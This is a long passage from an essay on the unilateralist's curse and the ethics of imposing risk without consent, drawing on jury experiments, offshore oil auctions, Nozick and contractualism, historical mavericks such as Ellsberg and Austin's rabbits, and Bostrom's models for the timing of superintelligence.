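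An actor who is a better judge than the others may still be wrong to ignore them. Suppose she is right 95% of the time and the other fourteen are each right 75% of the time. Her favourable judgement alone makes the odds nineteen to one in favour, so it counts for almost as much as three of theirs. But if all fourteen have considered the action and refused, the odds are about 250,000 to one against her. Other optimists may also be just as sure that they are the better judge.

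There is evidence that people do reason from the decisive case when conditions are favourable. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey gave groups of three or six people a problem like a jury's, in which each person received private evidence of guilt or innocence. They varied whether a group decided by majority or needed unanimity to convict, and whether its members could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, giving up their power to block a conviction alone, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

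The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model implies more wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, but the experiment produced fewer. That could happen if enough subjects kept following their own evidence. If so, part of the curse would survive even among people who partly correct for it. The subjects also had an easier task than most capable actors, since they knew the size of their group and all considered the same problem at the same time.

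The evidence from oil auctions is more encouraging than the mixed results described earlier. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) examined 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana that received bids between 1954 and 1970. Nobody had drilled in these areas, so the companies had only seismic surveys to go on and often interpreted them differently. The study estimated each tract's actual value from its production up to 1991, less drilling costs and royalties, and compared this with the bids of the twelve most active companies and consortia.

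The companies' average profit was about the same on tracts with more than six large potential bidders as on tracts with six or fewer. If they had ignored the bad news in winning, they should have earned less where they faced more rivals. Winning with a given bid lowered a tract's expected value by an average of $2.73 million on the less contested tracts and $6.13 million on the more contested ones, in 1982 dollars. Most of the large companies seem to have allowed for this. On the more contested tracts, they bid around a third of a tract's average value to a company that won it at that price. The data were inconsistent with a model in which bidders look only at their own surveys.

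The companies seem to have overestimated the value of less contested tracts when they bid high, and Texaco generally bid more than its tracts turned out to be worth.

The oil companies did much better than the students in the company-buying experiment. But they employed specialists, as well as scouts who watched their rivals' surveys. They also had a lot of practice. Even the least active of the twelve companies bid about 160 times, on roughly 13% of the tracts. A nation deciding whether to cool the planet would have no such record to learn from. It might reason just as well, but the auctions are weak evidence that it would.

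### Rules for deferring

An actor who defers to the group can keep her own opinion and only has to accept that it won't settle the matter. Deference also keeps the members' opinions independent, which the group needs because a vote among people who have all adopted the prevailing view contains little more information than one person's opinion.

Bostrom and colleagues start with a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest person able to act decides and everyone else refrains. This removes the curse, since the tallest person is no more likely than anyone else to be the most optimistic. It also requires no discussion, provided everybody knows who is tallest. But the group's decision is then subject to one person's errors and biases, and governments seem unlikely to accept such a rule.

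The table shows how well different rules do on average with five actors, calculated on the same assumptions as the 0.54 threshold. Each result is a percentage of the value the actors would gain if they knew the truth.

| Rule for five actors | Value obtained |
|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 53% |
| The tallest decides | 71% |
| Each uses the best common threshold | 83% |
| Majority vote | 88% |
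| All estimates pooled | 91% |

Here correcting for the error alone works better than leaving the decision to one person, the reverse of the result for the fifteen scientists. The scientists had only yes-or-no impressions, but actors with graded estimates can wait for a very high one, which is more likely to reflect real value. How well a careful actor can do alone therefore depends partly on whether the evidence is ever strong enough to stand out, and it may not be for an act that nobody has tried.

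A more practical rule is to follow existing laws and customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone followed them. For example, after two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed in 2003 to screen papers for dangerous content and seek outside advice. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have made publication depend less on whichever editor was least worried. People are also more likely to accept an existing procedure than a new one.

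Existing institutions are weakest on international questions. There may be no relevant international law, and obeying national law only moves the curse from individuals to nations. Even if each of the twenty nations in the sulphate example decided democratically, the nation most in favour would still decide for the rest. An institution may also be biased, and everyone who defers to it then adopts its bias.

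Where no suitable institution exists, the actors can create a procedure, as biologists did when they halted recombinant DNA research in 1974, or hold a majority vote. In Bostrom and colleagues' version, each actor promotes a vote among those capable of acting, accepts the result and encourages others to accept it. A majority vote effectively uses the median estimate, so one extreme opinion can't decide it. Suppose five estimates of an act's value are −2, −1, −0.5, 0.2 and 5. The highest estimate and the average are both positive, but the act loses the vote by three to two. Voting also reduces the effect of individual biases, unless everyone shares them. Its main drawback is that the actors have to find one another, communicate and trust that the losers will comply.

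If the actors can't hold a vote, each can imagine one instead, and act only if she thinks a majority of the capable actors would be in favour. This requires no contact between them, and it works well when she has a fair idea of what the others think. The researcher who mentioned the airborne virus at the conference presumably knew that most of his colleagues were against it, and he would not have mentioned it if he had followed this rule.

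The imagined vote is much less useful to someone who knows nothing about the others' views. Suppose one of the fifteen scientists has a good impression, which is 75% likely to be right. If publication is good, most of the others have probably noticed, so she should expect a majority in favour with a probability of about 75%. She publishes, as does everyone else with a good impression, and the chance that at least one scientist publishes when publication is bad returns to 98.7%. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people may overestimate how far others share their views, and say that the rule still helps if the optimists realise that they are optimists. The scientists in this example have no way of finding that out, so they would do better to use the decisive case or ask the others.

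A real vote gives the losers a reason to change their minds. If the fifteen scientists vote eight to seven against publishing, there is one more impression against than in favour, so a scientist who trusts the others' judgment as much as her own should put the chance that publication is good at 25% and no longer want to publish. The exceptional judge who is right 95% of the time could still disagree. After losing by eight to seven she should put the chance at 68%, but after losing by nine to six, at only 19%. So even she would have to comply against her own judgment only when the vote is very close.

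Bostrom and colleagues suggest a reason for her to comply in those cases that a rule consequentialist could accept. On that view, an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, and a rule against overriding the group is plausibly one of them. People who hold other moral theories could treat deference as a rule of thumb that makes them less likely to do harm. Both justifications depend on the danger of being mistaken about the common good. They have less force for someone in the free driver's position, who may agree with the majority about every fact and still want something different. If she should accept the vote, it must be because of what she owes the people who would bear the consequences.

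## The view that those at risk must consent

A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without asking wrongs the patient, even if the operation was a good idea and goes well. The consent view holds that an actor who exposes people to a grave risk without their agreement wrongs them in the same way, even if the actor estimated the odds correctly and nobody is harmed.

The consent view supports restraint without assuming that actors make errors. The unilateralist's curse arises only when several actors have fallible estimates, but the surgeon is one person and could be infallible. If a single country could cool the planet and knew exactly what would happen, there would be no curse, but the other countries could still object that nobody had asked them. The consent view therefore also applies to the free driver, who would act even with better evidence.

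The consent view also conflicts with the idea that only expected harm matters. Suppose the choice is between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so anyone who only minimises expected deaths has to expose the one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) points out that a reasonably complete ethics of risk has to distinguish risks that people take voluntarily or accept from risks that others impose on them against their will, a distinction that adding up probabilities and harms leaves out.

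### Paying people instead of asking them

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the political philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asks why people should not be free to infringe one another's rights as long as they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off. One reason is that the victim cannot bargain for a share of the gain. Suppose a company would pay up to $500 to cross a farmer's field, and the farmer would accept $100. If they negotiated, they would probably settle somewhere in between, but a company that crosses first and compensates afterwards pays only $100 and keeps the whole gain.

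Another reason is that people fear being harmed even when they know they would be compensated. Someone might envy a neighbour who received $2,000 for a broken arm, but would be afraid if a stranger said, "I might break your arm next month and pay you $2,000." People who were threatened this way but never injured would get nothing for their anxiety. Some injuries also cannot be compensated, so a rule that allows harm only with full compensation in effect forbids them.

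Nozick does not conclude that people must always get consent first, because sometimes nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, or finding out would cost more than the act is worth. He lists three possible rules for risky acts: prohibit the act, allow it if the actor compensates those it harms, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone it puts at risk.

If the possible harm is extinction, a duty to compensate only the victims costs the actor nothing, because either there are no victims or nobody is left to pay or collect. For ordinary risks of death, Nozick suggests that people could sell, while alive, the right to the compensation due if they are killed. This would not work for extinction, since nobody would buy a right to a payment due only after everyone is dead.

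In principle, an actor could compensate everyone in advance. If each of eight billion people would accept $100 for a one-in-100,000 chance of death, this would cost $800 billion. But some people would accept no sum for a risk that also threatened their children and everything else they cared about. Nozick notes that the best way to discover what price people would have agreed to is to negotiate with them, so the actor would again have to ask for their consent.

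An actor that holds back might also deserve compensation. Nozick takes this possibility seriously for a person with epilepsy whom the law forbids to drive, because not driving is a major disadvantage in a society built around cars. But he denies that people who stop someone from playing Russian roulette on them owe that person anything, or that residents must compensate a factory owner for giving up an efficient but very risky process. Someone who wants to send messages to the stars seems closer to the factory owner, since by holding back they would lose a project but not an ordinary part of life.

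### The paralysis objection

Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. If everyone put at risk had to agree first, any resident could stop everyone else from driving through town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as a society of stalemates. Asking the whole world would be worse, since 8,000 people would refuse even if only one in a million did. Requiring unanimous consent makes every act a spoiler case, because any one of billions of people could veto it.

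A veto can also leave people exposed to harms the act would have prevented, and they have not consented to those either. Defenders of the consent view can answer that failing to protect someone is different from endangering them. Nozick, for example, holds that an act that lowers other people's welfare can be banned only if it also infringes their rights. This answer depends on a moral distinction between doing and allowing harm, which many consequentialists reject.

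The demand for unanimous consent is therefore too strong, and most replies weaken it. Philosophers developed these replies mainly for routine risks such as traffic, and have paid less attention to extinction, even where one might expect it. In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, McLaughlin suggests that philosophers of climate justice have mostly avoided the subject because a threat of that size doesn't arise under the assumptions of their ideal theories.

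### Thresholds and fair exchanges

One reply requires consent only for risks above a certain size. Nozick finds no principled way to set the limit. Suppose it applies to expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit cannot be higher than the harm of losing a penny. If death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death reaches that limit, which would rule out many ordinary activities. Sune Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) concludes that the paralysis objection seems fatal to a right against risk unless there is an adequate account of the limit.

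Regulators still set limits on risk, and a very large risk would exceed almost any of them. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The experts put five of 24 AI risks above that level even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. But in a unilateralist situation, people often disagree about how large the risk is. If each actor may go ahead whenever it thinks the risk is below the limit, the most optimistic actor again decides for everyone. A limit can therefore keep the consent view from blocking every risky action, but it makes the view vulnerable to error unless someone other than the actor estimates the risk.

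The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a different solution, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right is overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. A may endanger B by driving because B may endanger A in the same way, and both gain from being able to drive. Charles Fried had earlier proposed a similar pool of normal risks. Nozick argued against Fried that children who die from such risks never enjoy the adult freedoms that were supposed to make the exchange worthwhile.

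Exchanging equal risks would be disastrous if the risk were human extinction. Suppose each of 100 countries could take one gamble with a 1% chance of ending humanity, in return for letting the others do the same. If the risks were independent, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving all of them.

Hansson also allows people to exchange different kinds of risks and benefits. Cooling the planet might pass his test if it protected the people it endangered from a greater danger and the benefits were fairly shared. Sending a message to a star is less likely to pass, because someone with no interest in contact gets little in return for the risk. The test depends on whether people benefit, not whether they agree, so an actor that overestimated the benefits could wrongly believe it had passed.

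### What people would agree to

Perhaps it is enough that people would agree under suitable conditions. John Rawls and John Harsanyi imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. In Rawls's version, they know nothing about the probabilities and choose the rules that make the worst position as good as possible. In Harsanyi's version, they know the probabilities and choose the rules with the highest expected value.

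Suppose an act has a benefit of 1 and a one-in-two-million chance of causing extinction, a loss of 1,000,000. Its expected value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so Harsanyi's choosers would accept it. Rawls's choosers, if they applied their rule here, would refuse it however small the chance of extinction, unless holding back could also end in extinction. Whether people would hypothetically consent therefore depends on how one describes the choosers.

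Hiding people's positions prevents them from favouring themselves, but this matters less if everyone would die together. According to the encyclopedia, the device is also unlikely to help with real risks, because not knowing one's place in society is a different kind of uncertainty from not knowing what a technology will do. In practice, the actor will use its own estimate of the danger to work out what everyone would accept.

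In Thomas Scanlon's version of contractualism, whether an act is wrong depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle allowing it. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and an objection fails if every alternative would burden someone else much more. It would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has an objection nearly as strong as his.

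Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling debris. If one judges the risk beforehand (*ex ante*), each person's complaint is tiny, and the loss to travellers from banning flights outweighs it. If one judges it by who ends up being harmed (*ex post*), somebody will almost certainly be badly hurt, and that person's complaint counts in full even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

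Judging risks beforehand can have callous results. Giving each resident 50 cents has the same expected value as promising $500,000 to anyone the debris hits, so a farmer who took his 50 cents and then lost an arm would have no further claim. Korbinian Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) also argues that contractualists should judge by outcomes. But judging by outcomes seems to ban air travel. Endörfer replies that full compensation would remove the victim's veto. Compensation can't do this if the victims would die, and he accepts that the activity should then generally stop unless it also prevents a greater number of comparable harms, as speeding ambulances presumably do.

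Endörfer's veto applies only when it is nearly certain that somebody will suffer the harm, so this stricter view does not forbid every gamble with extinction. The table compares two acts with the same expected number of deaths among eight billion people.

| | A separate 1-in-100,000 chance of death for each person | A single 1-in-100,000 chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 80,000 | 80,000 |
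| Chance that anyone dies | Practically certain | 1 in 100,000 |
| Complaint judged beforehand | Small for each person | Equally small for each person |
| Complaint judged by who suffers | Counts in full | May be discounted |

It seems wrong that a nearly certain death among a few residents could justify a veto while a gamble with everyone's life could not. One possible solution is that contractualists judge general principles, and a principle that let every capable actor take such gambles would apply many times. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of extinction would exceed 99% after 500 gambles, and the complaint would then count in full. With a risk of one in 100,000, it would take about 460,000 gambles to reach a 99% chance, so this solution does little to address small risks.

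Another possibility, as *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes, is to discount complaints for chance but not for ignorance. Nobody on Earth knows whether a civilisation at the target star is listening, but the answer is already settled. If a hostile one is there, the objective risk could be high even if everyone's estimate is low. A sender might then wrong all of humanity with no way of finding out beforehand.

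Some complaints do not depend on the odds. Endörfer thinks people could reasonably reject a rule that let anyone fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, provided they paid in full for any injury. In his view, no payment would change this, because some conduct is objectionable in itself, for example when it threatens people's autonomy. He quotes Peter Railton's warning against making compensation "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". This objection is close to the consent view, and it applies to a risk of extinction whatever the probability. But drivers do not consult everyone they endanger either, so driving must be acceptable for some other reason.

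### Authorisation by fair institutions

A plausible reason is that drivers follow rules that their neighbours had a say in. A legislature sets speed limits and requires licences, and it can tighten the rules if people think the roads are too dangerous. Nozick observes that mining or running trains may endanger passers-by as much as compulsory Russian roulette played with a gun that has enough chambers. A society might allow the trains and forbid the roulette because trains are more valuable, but without a central body nobody is entitled to make that decision for everyone.

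Of the replies to the paralysis objection, this one works best when the risk is extinction, because it needs neither compensation nor repeated exchanges, and someone other than the actor judges the risk. However, it gives up individual consent. If 60% of people approve an act, the other 40% bear the risk against their will. This is tolerable for speed limits partly because opponents can campaign to change them. Nobody could reverse an extinction, which is a reason to require more than a bare majority. But raising the required share lets a smaller minority block a good act.

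The institution also has to represent the people at risk. A national parliament can speak for its own citizens but not for foreigners, and no existing body clearly has the authority to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of humanity. In other dangerous industries, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability put pressure on those responsible. For AI, these mechanisms are new or missing, and people at risk have little recourse. People who demand international consultation before anyone answers an extraterrestrial signal, or public approval before anyone builds superintelligence, are trying to fill this gap.

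An actor does not have permission just because there is nobody to ask. A surgeon with an unconscious patient may operate if the patient would otherwise die, but should postpone an optional operation until the patient wakes. By analogy, an actor could go ahead without authorisation if waiting would probably be catastrophic for the people the actor is endangering. It would need much better grounds for believing this than the surgeon usually needs, because it has no comparable record of past emergencies.

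### Who should have a vote

A vote can correct errors without getting the consent of those at risk. Bostrom and colleagues usually assume a vote among the actors capable of the act, who are often easy to identify, but they also question this choice. If two of three capable actors favour an act that nearly all of the millions of other people affected think harmful, a vote among the three may lift the curse, but it would approve the act without giving those other people a say.

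Bostrom and colleagues add that such a vote may favour enthusiasts, because sceptics may never have acquired the means to act. In the model with V* = −1, about 16 of 100 countries would wrongly judge the act good. If only those 16 acquired the means and none changed its mind, they would vote unanimously to act, although the other 84 countries were against it.

There is also a case for excluding some capable actors from a vote. Suppose five nations can cool the planet and four agree to accept the result of a vote. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that including it would be unfair, because the others are giving up some of their freedom to decide and the fifth is not. Excluding it might encourage nations to commit themselves, though it wouldn't stop the fifth from acting. But if those at risk must consent, it isn't obvious that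 the fifth nation's citizens should lose their say because their government refuses to be bound, since they would be exposed like everyone else.

Another option is to limit the vote to people competent to judge the act. This makes sense if the only aim is accuracy, but a patient does not need medical training to refuse an operation. Experts can also be wrong, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that for a non-expert, this possibility may be a dominant part of the risk.

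Deciding which risks are worth taking depends on values as well as knowledge. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the dominant approach to studying existential risk rests on moral assumptions most people don't share, including utilitarianism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority). It also argues that this approach serves the interests of elites who contribute to the risk. These objections are a reason not to let specialists decide alone, even if their estimates are right. Specialists could instead advise a wider electorate.

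The consent view most naturally gives everyone affected a vote. Nobody has ever held a vote of all humanity, many voters would barely have heard of the subject, and children would need others to speak for them. A randomly chosen assembly with time to hear the evidence would be more practical, but representatives would still be approving the risk for people who had not each consented to it.

People who are not yet born cannot vote, but some of them will exist whether or not the act goes ahead. A person born in 2060 could die in 2080 from the response to a message someone sends today. Contractualists can take account of that person's complaint, because they consider the standpoints people will occupy and do not need to know who those people will be. People who would never be born because humanity had died out are a different case. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*,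 name Scanlon as the most notable philosopher to hold that merely possible people should have no weight in moral deliberation. On his view, extinction is wrong because of what it does to people who actually exist at some time, not because it prevents all the generations that might have followed.

Requiring future people's actual consent would rule out every irreversible act, since there would always be more people to ask. A more workable model is a guardian, who may accept some risk to a child for the child's own good. A guardian for future generations might accept a dangerous act that protected them from a worse danger, but would have little reason to accept one that mainly satisfied the curiosity of people alive today. If waiting is safe, the guardian could also leave the decision to those generations, who will probably know more and can still choose to go ahead.

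## The view that acting without agreement does more good than harm

A rule that people must wait for agreement also stops some good acts. Defenders of acting alone think it would stop so many that it would do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. Some people who did good could not have waited for those around them to agree. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic disinfect their hands, and far fewer mothers died, but most of his profession rejected his explanation. Harriet Tubman led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler saved Jewish workers from the Nazis.

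These defenders also think people are already too reluctant to act alone. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, many subjects gave an answer they could see was wrong because everyone else in the room had given it. Loyalty to friends and colleagues has a similar effect, and dissenters may lose their funding, their job or their freedom. There are already few innovators, because finding a better way to do something is hard, and a principle of conformity would discourage them further. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, defenders say most people already understand the danger and well-meaning individuals cause little of it. They would rather hear arguments about the specific harm than a general warning against acting alone.

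Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this. They write that if one "backtests" their principle on history, it is "not at all clear" that following it would have made things better, because mavericks and dissidents often began what people now regard as important progress. But they think the curse could be real and still have done some good. If other pressures made people too reluctant to act, the curse may have brought lone action closer to the right level.

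Suppose that in the five-actor model, social pressure already keeps each actor from going ahead unless their estimate is above 1, which has the same effect as the shared pessimism described earlier. If the actors also correct for the curse and raise their threshold to 2, the chance that somebody carries out a harmful act (V* = −1) falls from 11% to below 1%, but the chance that the group misses a good one (V* = +1) rises from 3% to 42%. The higher threshold is worse when the gains and losses are about equal, but it could be better if the harm were much larger than the benefit.

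Bostrom and colleagues suspect that the pressure to conform has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for being original and first. If so, the curse may be more dangerous in science than it used to be. But the pressure surely varies by setting. An astronomer who wants to send a message into space probably faces much less of it than an official who wants to expose a government secret.

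### Galileo and other mavericks

In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues give a more awkward example, which the published version omits. The principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun. Bostrom and colleagues admit that this is embarrassing, and add in a note that few others may have been able to do what Galileo did and that some of those involved may not have cared only about the common good.

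A better reply is that other people could have corrected Galileo if he had been wrong. Astronomers could look through their own telescopes, and a false theory of the planets would have killed nobody. Similarly, doctors could have stopped disinfecting their hands if it had not helped. The argument for restraint is about irreversible acts that may harm everyone, and few famous mavericks did anything like that. Tubman and Schindler don't fit the model for another reason. Their opponents had different goals from theirs, so there is no reason to think that the average opinion of everyone involved would have been closer to the truth.

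Defenders of lone action also cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. He relied on his own judgment, but used it to avoid setting off something irreversible. These examples are therefore good evidence against asking people to conform in general, but weak evidence against restraint in the much smaller class of acts that could be catastrophic.

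### Ellsberg and the Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg is a harder case. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Many other people had access to the study, any one of them could have leaked it, and nobody could have undone a leak. As Bostrom and colleagues observe, most of Ellsberg's peers presumably did not think a leak would serve the common good. If he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

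Bostrom and colleagues find this result unattractive and suggest that the imaginary vote could include more people. The American public, or opponents of the war in other countries, might have voted for publication. But they had not read the documents, and Ellsberg could not show them the documents without leaking them. To get around this, a note in the 2013 draft proposes that the person with the secret imagine that outsiders know it, and ask whether they would then vote to release it in the real world, where most people do not know it.

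This probably allows Ellsberg to go ahead, but he still has to predict a vote that nobody can hold. If a hundred officials each made that prediction, the one most confident of public support would leak. The curse would then apply to their predictions of the vote instead of their estimates of the leak's value. The staff of *The Progressive* could likewise have imagined that the public wanted to know how the hydrogen bomb worked.

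A stronger defence of Ellsberg is that his colleagues' silence was poor evidence that leaking was wrong. They would have risked prison and their careers by leaking, and some may have helped to make the policy that the papers exposed. Similarly, a scientist learns little from her colleagues' silence if they never considered publishing. But anyone who believes that others are holding back out of cowardice or self-interest can reason the same way, so the argument needs some independent evidence of why they are holding back.

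The 2013 draft raises a related worry, omitted from the published version, that conformity could make powerful groups more powerful. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them could destroy by leaving. Society would be better off if each boss left as soon as it suited him. But bosses who believed they were serving the common good might follow the principle of conformity and stay, since the principle also forbids spoiling a joint project on one's own. Officials who share a secret could protect one another in the same way. The worry is serious if only the group's members get a vote, but much less so if the people they affect get one too.

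### The rabbits of 1859

Thomas Austin's rabbits are the standard counterexample. Twenty-four reached Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859, and within three years there were thousands on his estate. Rabbits then spread across Australia at about 100 kilometres a year, faster than any other introduced mammal on record, and in 50 years they covered an area 13 times as large as their native range in Spain and Portugal. They still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year.

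Austin's responsibility was long in doubt because others had brought rabbits to Australia before him. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared the genes of 187 rabbits from Australia, New Zealand, Britain, France and domestic breeds. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single genetic group that stretched across thousands of kilometres. The other five came from Sydney and a nearby national park, and seemed to descend from separate introductions that had never spread far. In the main group, genetic diversity fell with distance from Austin's estate, as expected if the rabbits had spread from there. Rabbits in this group also shared more rare genetic variants with rabbits from south-west England, where Austin's family had caught the ones they sent him.

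Some earlier genetic studies concluded that the invasion had several origins, but according to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australia rabbit plague puzzle*, they had not sampled the European and domestic populations needed to tell the introductions apart. Alves and colleagues accept that farmers may have made Australia easier to invade by creating pasture and killing predators. But if that were the whole explanation, several local populations should have spread, and the researchers found only one that did. They think Austin's rabbits succeeded because they were partly wild, whereas most earlier arrivals were domestic animals, some tame and floppy-eared.

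One person's act probably did set off the invasion, but the study also makes Austin's mistake easier to understand. His belief that a few rabbits could do little harm fit seventy years of experience. Before him, people had imported rabbits into mainland Australia more than 90 times, starting in 1788, and none of those importations had led to an invasion, even though at least 30% were reportedly releases into the wild.

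That experience was weaker evidence than it looked. If each release had carried a 3% risk of an invasion, 27 releases in a row would still have had a 44% chance of doing no harm. Austin's rabbits also differed from most of the earlier ones in a way that mattered.

Removing the rabbits proved impossible. In 1950 Australia introduced the myxoma virus, which killed over 90% of them. According to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, within two years milder strains of the virus had appeared and the rabbits were evolving resistance.

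### Why a good record can mislead

Lists of mavericks and disasters cannot show whether acting alone has done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better, perhaps because they were rarer than the failures but more extreme. Memory can also be biased the other way, because nobody remembers the discoveries that people were too frightened to pursue, so the harm done by conformity goes largely unseen.

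Even a complete record could mislead if the worst outcomes were rare. Suppose each act of a certain kind brings a gain of 1, except that one in a thousand brings a loss of 10,000. On average, each act does about 9 units of harm. Yet after 500 such acts, there is a 61% chance that nothing has gone wrong, in which case anyone looking back would conclude that the acts were a good idea.

Nobody would survive human extinction to look back on it, so no record that people consult will include it. Humanity's long survival is also weak evidence about the risk from lone acts that could kill everyone, because hardly any past lone acts could have done so. Even Austin's mistake, which was among the worst of its kind, left Australians able to study it 163 years later.

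The 2013 draft offers luck as another explanation for a good record, since a gambler who bets irrationally can still win. It would be surprising if irrational bets kept winning for centuries, unless they were all really the same bet. Everyone who defied authority to pursue science may in effect have been betting that new knowledge would benefit humanity, so a thousand successes might be no better evidence than one.

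According to the draft, people should adopt the principle if mavericks were merely lucky. If the curse was instead offsetting too much conformity, removing only the curse could make matters worse, unless people have since become less conformist. The published version keeps only the conformity explanation. Luck is harder to test, since a single successful bet looks much the same whether it was wise or foolish.

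### When institutions catch the mistakes

Another reason lone action has so often turned out well, Armstrong argues, is that institutions frequently contain the curse, so society does not need every individual to reason perfectly. For example, a researcher running a computer search may find a molecule that looks promising against malaria but could have side effects. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass it on, even though the many rivals running similar searches might seem a reason for caution, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such problems. Markets work in a similar way. Most people may be right that an entrepreneur's new business will fail, but it can still be good for society that somebody tries.

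He makes three exceptions. The first is tail risk, a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. When critics questioned experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous, the scientists relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities, and general arguments for pursuing knowledge. These safeguards had developed for ordinary research, and there was no reason to think they could handle a possible pandemic.

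Another exception is areas with weak regulation. In the 1920s governments were not equipped to control pollution, so nothing prevented the designer of leaded petrol from causing harm with it. The last exception is new technology, which governments seldom regulate well in advance. A large company can release a product to a huge number of people at once, and if it is popular, the government may be unable to withdraw it even if it badly harms some of them. A small company has less reason to worry, since regulators can stop it more easily. Armstrong wrote in 2016 that future AI, though not the AI of that time, belonged to all three categories.

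His account fits the history well. Other people could usually test, ignore or undo what mavericks did, and the worst results came where they could not. But he may be too confident about geoengineering. He thinks a single city is very unlikely to begin a project with global consequences over the world's objections, because international problems such as pollution usually lead to long negotiations. Countries can negotiate about pollution while it builds up, but they would have less time if one actor could do most of the damage before the talks began.

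### The cost of waiting

The case for acting alone is strongest when delay does serious harm. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that delaying very advanced technology would be an enormous loss, because such technology could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and each year of delay means that some of those lives never happen.

However, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should care more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can realistically speed up or delay technology only by years or decades. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

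If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay would lose one billionth of that time, while a 1% chance of extinction would lose 1% of it on average, or 10 million years. Waiting 50 years would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in 20 million. But the same reasoning can support acting alone, because someone who believed that their act would lower the risk of extinction even slightly would have an overwhelming reason to go ahead. The most optimistic actor would again be the most likely to believe this.

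In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only how superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, would affect people who are already alive. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

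In his simplest model, people now have 40 years left to live on average. A successful launch would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

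This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while research makes the launch safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the danger declines. People now alive gain most from a launch as soon as the chance of disaster has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research reduces the danger by 10% a year, the limit is about 19%. The table shows how long people should wait if the chance of disaster starts at 50%. The last column applies the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* to the same problem, assuming that a billion years are at stake, safety keeps improving at the same rate and nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime.

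| Yearly fall in the danger | Wait if only people now alive count | Wait if all future generations count |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | About 1,500 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 169 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 28 years |

The difference comes almost entirely from whose lives count. Most people now alive would die before the benefits arrived if the wait were long, while a century's delay hardly matters for future generations. The last column also depends heavily on the assumption that waiting is safe. If humanity faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every year from other causes, and a successful launch would end that danger, the wait in the middle row would fall from 169 years to about 38.

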